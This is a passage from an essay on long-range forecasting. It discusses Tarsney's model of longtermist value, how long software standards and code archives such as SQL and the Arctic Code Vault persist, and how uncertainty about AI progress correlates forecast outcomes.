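Here *V* is the number of healthy years people live in each calendar year, about six billion. The gain exceeds 10,000 years only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or roughly one event in 80 million years. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, an Earth-bound civilisation would probably face greater risks than that. If humanity instead settles other stars, the value at stake grows with the cube of time, and the research is the better choice as long as *r* is below about 0.000135, a threshold more than 10,000 times as high.

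Uncertainty about *r* favours the research, as it favoured SQL's survival, because the average depends mostly on the lowest rates. In Thornley's example, somebody assigns small probabilities to a very low *r* and to an enormous future population, and the research comes out more than a hundred billion times better than the health programmes. Tarsney regards this as a reason for caution, since the result depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains.

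The model is about civilisation, but Tarsney's conditions for a lasting difference also apply to technologies. The state that an action brings about has to persist, and the state that would have existed without it must also have been able to persist. If IBM had chosen QUEL instead of SQL in the 1970s, databases today would probably use a different language. But if some event would end the use of either language by 2200, IBM's choice will make no difference to the databases of 3026.

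Tarsney knew of no collection of forecasts with horizons beyond a century that could be used to measure accuracy. He also found few historical cases of people successfully predicting the distant future. One possible example is the founders of family fortunes, who may have foreseen some of the effects of their wealth on their descendants.

### Keeping code and using it

It is sometimes easy to make a difference that lasts but hardly matters. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. Whoever buries it can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

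GitHub's Arctic Code Vault is an attempt to preserve software for a thousand years. In July 2020 the company placed 186 reels of film, holding 21 terabytes of code, in a former coal mine on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The code is a snapshot of the site's active public projects from that February. The reels include a guide for readers who may know nothing about today's computers. The snapshot leaves out private code, so most of the programs that run banks are missing.

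One could make three forecasts about the vault. The first is that the film will still be readable in 3020, which depends mostly on chemistry and the mine. The second is that somebody will decode the film and run a program from it, which also requires people with the skill and a reason to try. The third is that people will depend on the code, and the vault does almost nothing to make that more likely. After forty years, people can still run the 1981 IBM PC version of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, but they no longer depend on it because offices switched to other spreadsheets in the 1980s.

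Dan Bricklin, co-creator of VisiCalc, argued in *Software That Lasts 200 Years* (2004) that companies selling packaged software are badly suited to making the programs that society relies on. His examples include the software that keeps public records and controls traffic lights and power stations (quoted in Dempsey, *Societal infrastructure software*, 2004). He wanted people to treat such software like bridges, dams and sewers. He noted that, under accounting rules, firms write off software over three to five years, rental housing over 27.5 and water mains over 60 or more (quoted in Isegoria, *Software That Lasts 200 Years*, 2004).

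Bricklin's essay proposes software that lasts 200 years, and only 22 years have passed since it was published. Old COBOL systems have already run for many times their accounting lives, but mostly because their owners were locked in, not because they were designed to last.

A reader of Techdirt's *Software That Lasts For Years And Years* argued that programming changes too quickly for a program to last, but that if the data format is public, somebody in 200 years can write a new program to read the data. A reply to Bricklin on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, recommended treating every storage medium as temporary. People would then preserve records by copying them repeatedly, as scribes did with papyrus rolls, and the function of storing records would outlast any one program.

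Renewal can work for a very long time. Diehl's *Does the Star Trek Computer Run on COBOL?* compares software with the Shinto shrines in Japan that builders have demolished and rebuilt every 20 years for more than 1,300 years. Keeping this up for a thousand years takes 50 rebuildings, and each needs about a 98.6% chance of success to give an even chance of completing them all. Even at Ise, the best-known example, rebuilding lapsed for more than a century of civil war before people revived it. Survivorship bias applies here too, so we can't infer from these shrines how often renewal works.

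### The pace of AI

AI could affect all of these forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Many people who develop AI expect much faster progress.

This disagreement matters most at short horizons. If such systems arrive by 2030, they will have at least six years to change how organisations store data before the ten-year SQL forecast comes due, but if they arrive in 2050 they can't affect it. Both dates are long before 2126, so a hundred-year forecast depends much less on when the systems arrive than on whether they keep using SQL. They might, because the data is already in SQL databases and they have learned from decades of SQL code, or they might move the data into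 formats that no person needs to read.

Because of this shared uncertainty, forecasts will also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten standards an 80% chance of lasting thirty years if AI leaves existing software mostly in place, and a 20% chance if AI replaces it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each standard has a 50% chance. If the standards' fates were independent, there would be only an 11% chance that at least eight would survive or at least eight would disappear. Because they all depend on AI, that chance is 68%. A forecaster who had given all ten a 90% chance might therefore have a good record in 2056 only because of one lucky guess about AI.

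The two conditional probabilities are more informative than the 50% alone. Readers can combine them with their own view of AI, and in 2056 a scorer can look up which condition came true and judge only the forecasts made for it.
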